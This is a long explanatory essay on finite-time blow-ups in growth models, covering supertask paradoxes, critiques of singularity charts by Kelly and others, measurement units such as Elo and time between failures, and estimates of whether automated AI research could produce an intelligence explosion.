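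J. F. Thomson, who coined the term "super-task" in 1954, tried to derive a contradiction with a lamp. The lamp is off at first. Someone switches it on after one minute, off half a minute later, on a quarter of a minute after that, and so on, so that all the switching is over after two minutes. Thomson argued that the lamp must then be either on or off, but that it can't be on, because nobody ever switched it on without later switching it off, and can't be off, because nobody ever switched it off without later switching it on.

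Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that Thomson's instructions cover only the moments before the two minutes are up. Each time the lamp is switched on, it is later switched off, but both happen before the end, so neither determines the lamp's state at the end. The lamp will be either on or off then, and the instructions allow both. The mistake is to assume that whatever holds at every step also holds once all the steps are over. For example, every number in the sequence 0.3, 0.33, 0.333, ... is below 1/3, but the number they approach is exactly 1/3.

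A puzzle from the mathematician John Littlewood is closer to a growth forecast than the lamp, whose state only alternates. Someone puts balls numbered 1 to 10 in a jar and takes out ball 1, then puts in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and continues ever faster so as to finish in a finite time. The jar holds 9 balls after one step, 18 after two and 27 after three, and the number of balls passes every finite level before the end. But at the end the jar is empty, because each ball came out at the step matching its number. (This assumes that no ball jumps back in at the last moment.) So even if a quantity did pass every finite level before a certain date, it would not have to be infinite on that date.

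An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* points out that Benacerraf's reply also creates a difficulty for the usual answer to Zeno. If the earlier steps do not settle the lamp's final state, they do not settle where Achilles is at the end of his run either. The entry therefore adds the physical principle that bodies move along continuous paths, so Achilles must be at the point that his earlier positions approach. Continuity cannot determine the value at t* of a quantity that blows up there, because the earlier values do not approach any number.

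Philosophers still dispute whether a convergent sum shows that the steps can be carried out. Garrett accepts that supertasks are logically possible but denies that the sum proves anything about Achilles. To run 10 metres in one second, Achilles must first run 5 metres in half a second. That shorter run also has infinitely many parts, so anyone who doubts that he can finish the whole run will also doubt that he can finish the first half. Adding up the times assumes that he can complete each part in its allotted time, which is what Zeno disputes. Defenders of the sum can repeat the argument for the first half, and then for the first half of that, but they never reach a part that Zeno would accept as possible.

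Garrett's regress does not apply to the computers. It depends on every part of a run being another run of the same kind, and Garrett exempts machines that work in separate steps, such as one that moves marbles one at a time. Each doubling of processor speed is likewise a finite project, and engineers have completed many. But a more modest objection does apply, because the sum gives the time the doublings would take if each kept to its schedule and is no evidence that any of them can. The 50th doubling would require the computers to design, build and start up a new processor in about a tenth of a microsecond.

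How hard a supertask is depends on what each step requires. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum noted that if the switch of Thomson's lamp travels the same distance every time, its speed has to increase without limit. He avoided this by having the switch move a shorter distance each time, at constant speed. This solution doesn't work for the computers, because each step has to produce a full doubling, however little time is left.

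But if Zeno was right that nothing can complete infinitely many steps, the computers must stop keeping to the schedule after some finite number of doublings, because year 4 arrives anyway. The argument puts no limit on that number, so it would rule out an infinite increase, which hardly anyone expects, but not a thousandfold or millionfold one.

### "An asymptote is approached but never touched"

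A vertical asymptote in a forecast marks a date, and that date will arrive even though the curve never touches the asymptote. Some people conclude from the lack of contact that the dramatic part of the forecast always lies in the future, which would be right for a ceiling.

Growth also reaches every finite level before the blow-up. In Solomonoff's case with R = 0.1, the research community reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks beforehand.

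The forecast is only that for every level, there is a date before t* by which the quantity has passed it. Ord, too, makes only this claim in describing what a singularity in such a model means. It is easily confused with the claim that there is a single date before t* by which the quantity has passed every level. The objection refutes only this second claim, which is false because the quantity is finite at every date before t*.

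The AIs in Yudkowsky's version experience every doubling as two years of work, so in their own time growth is exponential and "never" is the right answer to when it reaches infinity. The four years are calendar years, which is how the people around them would measure the time.

### Ever-shorter intervals with no finite total

Believers in a coming singularity can misuse Zeno too. *A Mathematical Proof of the Singularity* (Morris, 2013), a light-hearted blog post dated 1 April, numbers all possible inventions 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. It cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's exponential charts and assumes that the interval between inventions keeps getting shorter. It concludes that the total time is finite, so people and machines will have invented everything by some calculable date. The supposed proof is an analogy with Achilles, whose ever-shorter steps take a finite time.

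Shrinking is not enough, however. Intervals of 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.33 years and so on, following the formula 1 + 1/n, get shorter forever but always exceed a year, so their total is plainly infinite. The total can be infinite even if the intervals shrink to nothing. Suppose that they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which mathematicians call the harmonic series. Group the terms after the first two:

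- 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/4 + 1/4, which is 1/2.
- 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 is more than four times 1/8, which is again 1/2.
- The next eight terms also add up to more than 1/2, as do the next sixteen.

There are infinitely many of these groups, so the total eventually exceeds any number of years, but it grows very slowly. The first thousand inventions take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4, and it would take about 10^43 inventions to fill a century. Someone watching the intervals shrink toward zero might well wrongly expect the total to have a limit.

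Achilles finishes in a finite time because each of his steps is a fixed fraction of the one before. Morris assumes only that the intervals between inventions shrink, which doesn't guarantee a finite total. Morris cites exponential charts as evidence for a finite total, but if the number of inventions grows exponentially, the interval after the nth invention is roughly proportional to 1/n, and these intervals add up to an infinite time, as in the harmonic series.

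The proof has another gap. Even if inventors made infinitely many inventions by some date, they need not have made every invention. They could have made every even-numbered one and none of the others.

Doublings can also follow the harmonic pattern. If successive doublings take D, D/2, D/3 and so on, the number of doublings grows exponentially with time, and the quantity itself grows as a double exponential. The rule y·log y produced the same kind of growth, which has no blow-up date. Ord notes that durations of 1/n shrink too slowly to produce a blow-up, whereas durations of 1 over n to any power above 1 shrink fast enough. With a power of 1.01 and a first step of one year, the total is about 101 years. The thousandth step is then only 7% shorter than in the harmonic series, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the Zeno condition,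 and it is central to whether feedback in AI research can have a blow-up date.

### Gains that shrink as well

Infinitely many steps in a finite time do not guarantee a blow-up, because each step may achieve less than the last. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.21. If these generations follow the same timetable as the computers, infinitely many of them are complete by year 4, and intelligence has risen by about 21%, nearly all of it in the first four generations.

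The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion was unsound, using a series in which the gains shrink so quickly that their total never passes a finite limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such a series by definition, because it requires each system to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. Enough steps of that size will pass any level. This answers the logical objection, but Chalmers acknowledges that it is open to question whether real systems would keep achieving the minimum gain.

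Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thinks that a 10% gain would more likely lead to breakthroughs and so to a larger gain next time. His example is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. The example is suggestive at best. It compares two people at one level of ability, and does not show whether the twentieth improvement would be as productive as the first. But Chalmers's conclusion does not need an infinite series. If a hundred sufficiently large gains are enough for superintelligence, it does not matter whether the gains shrink after that.

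Shrinking gains do not always impose a limit, either. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence eventually passes every level, though it takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 billion to increase tenfold. Ord shows that growth in steps has a blow-up date only if the durations have a finite total and the gains do not. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. The table combines two timetables with two patterns of gains.

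| Time per generation | Gain per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years | 10% every time | Passes every level before year 4 |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years | 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | Levels off at 1.21 by year 4 |
| 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years | 10% every time | Passes every level, but has no blow-up date |
| 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years | 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | Approaches 1.21 but never reaches it |

### A ball that bounces infinitely often

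The bouncing ball is a harmless Zeno model that physics students learn. Suppose a ball falls from one metre and keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce. It reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, and its first bounce keeps it in the air for 0.72 seconds. Each later flight lasts 80% as long as the previous one, so the flights take 0.72/(1 − 0.8), or 3.6 seconds, in total. In the model, the ball bounces infinitely many times and comes to rest about 4.1 seconds after its release.

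The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosophers John Earman and John Norton used such a ball to design a version of Thomson's lamp. If the ball closes an electrical circuit whenever it touches a metal plate, the lamp goes on and off infinitely many times and ends up on, because the ball comes to rest on the plate. If contact breaks the circuit instead, the lamp ends up off. Both lamps follow Thomson's pattern of switching, which supports Benacerraf's view that the pattern alone does not determine the final state.

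No real ball bounces infinitely many times. In the model, the ball rises only about a tenth of a millimetre after the 20th bounce and about the width of an atom after the 50th, when it no longer makes sense to call the motion bouncing. The predicted stopping time is still good because all the flights after the 20th bounce last only about a twentieth of a second in total, so it barely changes whether the ball makes infinitely many of them or none.

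The comparison between the ball and growth forecasts works for the date but not for the size. If the computers stop improving after their 20th doubling, they stop two minutes before year 4, so the predicted date is nearly as accurate as the ball's predicted stopping time. But the missing doublings are the largest ones, unlike the real ball's missing bounces, which are the smallest. Stopping at the 20th doubling rather than the 30th reduces the final speed by a factor of about a thousand.

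Sornette and Cauwels treat the blow-up date in a financial market as the point by which a price can no longer stay on its current path, and they expect the actual change slightly earlier. Their example is a warning, published in June 2005, that the US housing market would change radically by mid-2006. House prices peaked early in 2006. This is one success, reported by the forecasters themselves, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

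## Vertical lines created by the graph or by the unit of measurement

A blow-up date is useful as a warning only if it comes from the growth itself. Some vertical lines in technology forecasts come from how the chart is drawn, and redrawing it a few years later moves them. Others come from the unit of measurement, and measuring the same progress in another unit would remove the infinity.

### An exponential looks vertical wherever the chart ends

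In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known objection to vertical lines on charts. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which is full of rising curves and puts the singularity in 2045.

Kelly's simplest example is an exponential curve on an ordinary linear chart. The vertical axis must extend to the last and largest value, which makes the earlier part of the curve look flat. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, but on a linear chart of that period it seems to stay near zero for most of the time and then rise steeply at the right-hand edge.

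Kelly illustrated this with drawings by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve looks vertical at year 30. When Winston extended the curve by ten years, that part looked flat and a new vertical stretch appeared at the new edge. Each further extension had the same effect. If the curve doubles every year, it rises at 87 degrees at the right edge of a square 30-year chart. On a square 40-year chart, it rises at less than 2 degrees in year 30, when it is at about a thousandth of the chart's height.

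This happens because the height of a point on an exponential curve, relative to the final height, depends only on how long before the end the point lies. A quantity growing at a steady 10% a year is at half its final height 6.9 years before the end and at a quarter 13.9 years before, whatever the final year is. Kelly concluded that a singularity read off such a curve is "simply a phantom" that has been near at every date in history and always will be.

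On a logarithmic chart, the exponential becomes a straight line and the vertical part disappears, as Winston's last drawing shows. This quickly exposes some false asymptotes, but not all. A double exponential on a logarithmic chart has the same shape as an exponential on a linear one, so it too seems to turn vertical wherever the chart ends.

### Counting back from the present

Kelly also criticised Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology, with the time since each event on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

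The line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity*, a blog post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum, who agreed with most of Kurzweil's argument, asked why the singularity was still 40 years away if the chart was right.

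The problem comes from the logarithmic horizontal axis, which gives every tenfold step the same space. It has room for a month ago, a day ago and a second ago, but it never reaches zero, which is the present. A straight line like Kurzweil's means that the gap between each event and the next is roughly a fixed fraction of the event's age, so the gaps shrink towards zero as the age does. Whoever draws the chart chooses which date counts as zero, and the singularity falls on that date.

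Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800. It would have put the singularity in 1800. A chart drawn when radio was invented, or when the first cities appeared, would also have put the singularity at the time it was drawn.

Kelly went too far in claiming that any log-log graph shows a singularity at time zero and that exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a graph. A quantity growing steadily at 10% a year was at 37% of its present value ten years ago, 90% one year ago and 99% about five weeks ago. On a log-log chart counted back from the present, it therefore levels off at today's value. Hyperbolic growth produces the straight line, as Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Kurzweil described the pattern in his chart as exponential, but the series behind it is hyperbolic.

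### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email and to Kelly at greater length. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that forecasters may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the quantity on a logarithmic one, and only if they have checked that the technology will not run into a limit. He said the log-log chart was meant to show only that change had sped up in the past.

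He also wrote that infinity was irrelevant. By "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past but where densities are still finite. He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects change along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The network's growth from 10 million to 80 million about ten years later looked identical on a logarithmic chart but had far greater consequences.

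This reply replaces the vertical line with a threshold, a level at which the technology starts to transform everything else. Kelly's argument does not work against thresholds, because a network that doubles every year goes from 10,000 nodes to 10 million in ten years, wherever the chart ends. But we can't identify the threshold from the curve, so a forecast of this kind needs separate evidence about it.

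Kurzweil was right about Drum's extension, though the title "Countdown to Singularity" encourages readers to extend the chart. But he also told Drum that a log-log plot cannot go into the future because of the nature of a logarithmic time axis, which is true only if zero is the present. If zero is a future date such as 2029, then 2006 is at 23 on the axis, 2019 is at 10 and 2028 is at 1. A forecaster can extend the line through all of them, which amounts to extrapolating a hyperbola. The mistake is to set zero at the present without evidence and then find a singularity there.

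### Does the date stay put?

A real blow-up date does not depend on the axes. The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) is undefined at year 10 whether the chart is linear or logarithmic, and ending the chart at year 5 does not make the date earlier. So the practical test for a vertical line is to re-estimate its date as new data arrive and see whether it moves.

For a hyperbola with r = 2, the estimate is easy, because the time left always equals the time that the latest doubling took. The hyperbola in the example doubles from 2.5 to 5 between years 6 and 8, and at year 8 there are two years left. The table applies this rule to three of the curves from earlier, all of which start at 1 with growth of 10% a year. (The formulas also give values before year 0, which some of these doublings need.)

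| Data end in | Date from the exponential | Date from the double exponential | Date from the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| year 3 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 10 |
| year 6 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10 |
| year 9 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 10 |
| year 20 | 26.9 | 21.0 | no value |

In year 3 all three curves give nearly the same date, so a single estimate does little to distinguish them. After that, the exponential's date is always 6.9 years away, which is the phantom Kelly describes. The double exponential's date recedes slowly at first, then by almost a year every year. Only the hyperbola's date stays at year 10. Real data are noisier, and fitting such dates to them raises separate statistical problems.

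The blog post *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* makes a claim about economic history that is the opposite of Kelly's story about Franklin. It plots the doubling time of the world economy and argues that an ancient Egyptian economist, a Roman, a medieval Burgundian and a Victorian would all have predicted infinite output in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. The claims differ because Kelly's Franklin sets zero at his own date, while the economists are supposed to extrapolate the trend in doubling times. If the post is right, the predicted date passed Kelly's test for thousands of years, until doubling times stopped falling around 1960.

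But the shape of the post's own chart also depends on where zero is placed. The chart counts years back from 2020, which the post calls "a random year" chosen to make the logarithmic axis work. When a commenter replotted the data with zero at 2050 and at 2100, the recent points bunched together so closely that a straight line could nearly pass through them. The choice mainly affects recent data. The span from 1960 to 2000 is more than three times as wide when years are counted back from 2020 as when they are counted back from 2100, while 10,000 BC is about 12,000 years back either way.

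The author replied with a chart by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that shows the same pattern with the size of the economy, instead of the date, on the horizontal axis. This design is better for the purpose because it doesn't require choosing a zero date. If the doubling time halves whenever the economy doubles, growth is hyperbolic with r = 2.

### Milestones and memory

Korotayev deals with the zero problem in Kurzweil's series by treating the date as unknown and choosing the one that makes a hyperbola fit best. The data are 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the sequencing of the human genome. Theodore Modis compiled the list, and Kurzweil used it for one version of the chart. The best-fitting date is 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which draws on entirely different sources, gives 2027. In both cases the number of milestones per year is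 roughly 2 divided by the years left, which means one per century 200 years before the date and one per thousand years 2,000 years before it. (Korotayev does not expect an explosion at that point. He reads it as the time when the pace of change begins to slow.)

So the date no longer depends on the axes, but it still depends on who chose the milestones. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Schmidhuber gives his own list of great events, with intervals that keep halving and converge around 2040. He then undermines it by imagining a historian in 1525 who notes that Europeans began printing books around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later and that the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540.

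Schmidhuber suggests that such lists may reflect the way people remember. History books might give one chapter to the events of one to two lifetimes ago, another to those of two to four lifetimes ago, another to those of four to eight, and so on. The chapters would then show a regular acceleration towards the date of writing, even if important events had occurred at a steady rate. Schmidhuber adds that he has a personal reason for caution, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence himself.

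Modis has similar doubts about his own list. In a passage reprinted in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes being told he should have included Facebook, and he wonders whether anyone in a thousand years will know what it was. He thinks our greater awareness of recent events could explain all of the crowding. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbolic series but concludes that most of the acceleration in these two lists is real.

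Korotayev's close fits do not settle the matter, because any list in which each event is a fixed fraction as old as the one before it will fit a hyperbola well, and memory of the kind Schmidhuber describes would produce such a list. The blow-up date depends mostly on the last few entries. Modis's list goes from the transistor and the structure of DNA, around 1950, to the internet and the human genome 45 years later. By Korotayev's formula, a gap of that length after 1950 implies a date of about 2042. If Modis had added the personal computer at 1975, the gap would have been 25 years and the implied date 2001. A better test would use lists that people drew up in 1800 or 1900, to see whether the implied dates also fall in the 2020s or only shortly after the lists were written.

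### Replies to Kelly twenty years on

Kelly republished the essay on Substack early in 2026. One reader replied that the argument works for smooth exponentials but not for phase transitions, in which the rules of a system change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when water freezes. Kelly agreed, admitted confusing the two ideas, and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now". The argument about charts still holds, but it is much less reassuring.

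A commenter called DavidSJ made a more damaging mathematical objection in a Hacker News discussion of Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which was that Kelly assumes exponential growth, while mathematical models of the singularity are superexponential. DavidSJ did not expect anything to become infinite, but argued that a quantity could still follow a hyperbola through many orders of magnitude before physical limits stopped it.

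No argument about charts can show whether anything actually grows like that. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano objected in a comment that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run, even if output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950. Annual population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1%, then to 1%. Christiano did not expect the rate to keep rising indefinitely, but asked whether there was room for growth of 10% or 100% a year.

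### When the infinity belongs to the unit

A blow-up date can stay the same each time forecasters re-estimate it and still be a product of the unit. For example, the number of degrees of longitude crossed per metre walked east or west rises without limit towards the North Pole, although the ice there is like the ice anywhere else. Someone who walks in a circle one kilometre from the pole crosses all 360 degrees in about 6.3 kilometres, while someone one metre from the pole crosses them in about 6.3 metres.

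Physicists met the same problem with black holes. In the usual modern form of the description that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, a quantity goes to infinity at the event horizon, and another infinity lies at the centre. It took physicists decades, as Ord recounts, to establish that the infinity at the horizon came only from the coordinates, the system of numbers used to label places and times. In better coordinates nothing becomes infinite there, and a falling spaceship would cross the horizon in a finite time by its own clock. No change of coordinates gets rid of the infinity at the centre, where the curvature of space-time itself grows without limit. Physicists call the removable kind a coordinate singularity and the other an essential singularity. (This is a different use of "essential singularity" from the mathematical one that von Neumann would have known.)

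Ord applies the distinction to AI using a standard engineering measure, the mean time between failures. Suppose a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Error rate | Average number of tasks per error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 5% | 20 | 95% |
| 9 | 1% | 100 | 99% |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0% | infinite | 100% |

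If every task takes an hour, the third column is also the mean working time between failures in hours. It follows the hyperbola 100/(10 − t) and obeys the growth rule dy/dt = 0.01·y², with a returns exponent of 2. The example contains no feedback, though someone who saw only this column might infer a powerful feedback loop. The engineers cut the error rate by one percentage point every year until it reaches zero at year 10. The infinite value at that point means only that the machine has stopped making mistakes.

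Here the process can continue after the blow-up date, because a system that makes no errors can go on making none. Ord notes, however, that many systems never quite reach zero errors. If the error rate halved every two years instead of falling by a fixed amount, the time between failures would double every two years and never become infinite. A forecaster can therefore check the assumption behind the asymptote by looking at how errors have fallen. The time horizon of AI models is somewhat like a time between failures, so according to Ord an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task in the test, not unlimited intelligence.

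The reciprocal of any quantity that grows to infinity goes to zero, so a finite reciprocal does not by itself show that the infinity is harmless. If world population followed a hyperbola to its end, land per person would reach zero on the blow-up date. Zero is finite, but reaching it would take infinitely many people, whereas a machine that makes no errors does not need infinitely many of anything. Whether an infinity is harmless therefore depends on what the finite-looking end state would require in people, energy or calculations.

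### Chess ratings and logarithms

The choice of unit can also change the shape of growth without creating or removing a blow-up date. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which are based on the results of their games. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, ignoring draws, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead to odds of 100 to 1.

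The last two columns of the table give two possible histories of a program that starts level with a player whose strength never changes. In one, the program gains 100 Elo points a year. In the other, its odds of winning against that player follow the hyperbola 10/(10 − t).

| Odds of winning | Elo lead | Share of games won | Steady Elo gains | Hyperbolic odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | year 0 | year 0 |
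| 10 to 1 | 400 | 91% | year 4 | year 9 |
| 100 to 1 | 800 | 99% | year 8 | year 9.9 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,200 | 99.9% | year 12 | year 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 2,400 | 99.9999% | year 24 | year 9.99999 |

With steady Elo gains, progress can correctly be described as linear in Elo, exponential in odds (which rise by 78% a year) or ever slower in the share of games won. A headline that chess programs are improving "only linearly" therefore depends as much on the rating system as on the programs, and Ord complains that research papers have contrasted chess with other fields in this way without noticing this. The problem is worse for intelligence in general. Even if researchers agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine which numbers to assign.

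In the hyperbolic history, taking the logarithm slows the growth enormously but doesn't remove the blow-up. The Elo lead passes any given level once the odds pass some larger but still finite level. The odds pass every finite level before the end of year 10, so the Elo lead does too. One second before then, the lead would still be only about 3,400 points, so a chart of ratings would show little sign of the blow-up until the last moment.

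Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Odds and Elo ratings are similar, and so is any other pair in which one is the logarithm of the other. Growth that is superexponential on one scale may be only exponential or linear on a similar one, but both scales have the same blow-up date, if there is one. Anyone trying to detect singular growth in AI therefore does not need to decide first whether the measure or its logarithm is more natural.

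The share of games won differs from both because it cannot exceed 100%. Under the hyperbola it reaches 100% at year 10, so the blow-up date becomes the date after which that one opponent can no longer beat the program. Under steady Elo gains it approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so 100% is a horizontal asymptote. A change of scale can remove a blow-up date by mapping an infinite range onto a finite one, or create one by doing the reverse, as when an engineer replaces error rates with times between failures.

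Ord's broader worry is that AI could have singular growth on a narrow measure while staying well short of human ability in other ways. One such measure is "effective compute", the computing available to a system, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such a check, performance might level off even if effective compute were unlimited. Ord also doubts that an infinite time between failures would contribute much to an intelligence explosion, since it measures how long a system can work without a mistake, not how fast it works.

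## Feedback in AI research and the time each cycle takes

AI systems already help write the code and run the experiments behind their successors. If they took over all of that work, better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. When AI replaces the researchers in a standard economic equation for research, the equation becomes the power law dy/dt = k·y^r, which reaches infinity in finite time if the returns exponent r is above 1.

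### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. In the form that Ord gives, it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The two exponents stand for two obstacles:

- λ, which is at most 1, reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling their number multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, or 1.52 if λ is 0.6.
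- β, which is above 0, reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, doubling A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(−β), or 0.76 if β is 0.4.

With a constant number of researchers, the returns exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population. If the number of researchers rises by 2% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 2% × λ/β a year, which is 3% with the values above.

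More efficient AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If C is the computing power devoted to research and A is now the efficiency of the software, then L = C·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this is a power law with r = 1 + λ − β, so it has a blow-up date exactly when λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which multiplies the rate by 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises by 15% per doubling, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. More computing power brings the blow-up date forward, but it can't create one if λ is below β.

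Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had already made the same substitution for computer hardware. Michael Kremer's model of world population contains a similar loop, between people and ideas. Ord also notes that A measures efficiency, so the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the substitution also assumes that AI does all of the research, which favours faster growth.

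### Estimates of λ and β

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with a toy model on fixed hardware. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the blow-up comes after 8 months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. The dividing line is a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

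Eth and Davidson summarise this as the number of times software capacity doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's equation. They also call it r, but it differs from the returns exponent 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 only when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether there is a blow-up date.

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare efficiency gains of 28% a year with workforce growth of about 7% a year, a ratio of 4. Most of the other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI. The last two columns show what each ratio would imply if λ were 1 and the first doubling took a month.

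| Field | λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last | Blow-up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | never |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter | 16 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter | 5.6 months |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter | 4.4 months |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter | 2.6 months |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 41% shorter | 2.5 months |

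Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the figures to account for gains that these studies miss, such as fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, and their best guess is roughly 1 to 4.

They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware in their scenario is fixed. In the past, computing power grew quickly, and researchers could pick the easy ideas at each new scale. Fixed hardware would also limit the number of experiments. But better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

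With λ again at 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last if the ratio is 0.5, and 29% less time if it is 2. The range includes both progress that soon fizzles out and a blow-up within months. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly concludes that the estimates give a substantial probability of a ratio above 1, but that the data are weak and the models misspecified.

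Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume a 60% chance that progress accelerates and calculate a chance of about 20% that at least ten years of progress would happen in one year. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are mostly judgement, and none is the probability of a literal blow-up.

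The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these effects overcomes diminishing returns, which can happen even if software alone does not pass the threshold. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

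### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) gives five reasons to doubt that growth of this kind could last: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow progress, physical limits constrain growth, and intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

Thorstad says ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept to Moore's law only because companies put vastly more labour and money into research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because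 it comes from the problems, not from whoever works on them.

All this is good evidence that β is above zero, but Jones's equation already assumes that, and a blow-up requires only that λ exceed β. The chip example suggests that it can. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while chips improved at a steady rate, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or roughly four doublings. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. The implied ratio λ/β is about 5, in line with the 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson cite for hardware. Ideas got much harder to find, but not fast enough to rule out a blow-up if the chips themselves had been doing all the research.

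A more serious problem is that evidence about returns describes only the conditions in which it was gathered. Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the dawn of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The estimates of λ/β cover decades, but people did the research in those decades and the hardware kept improving. Eth and Davidson accept that the ratio must eventually fall to zero as software nears its limits, but they see no reason why those limits should lie just above the first AI systems able to do the research. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much room for improvement remains.

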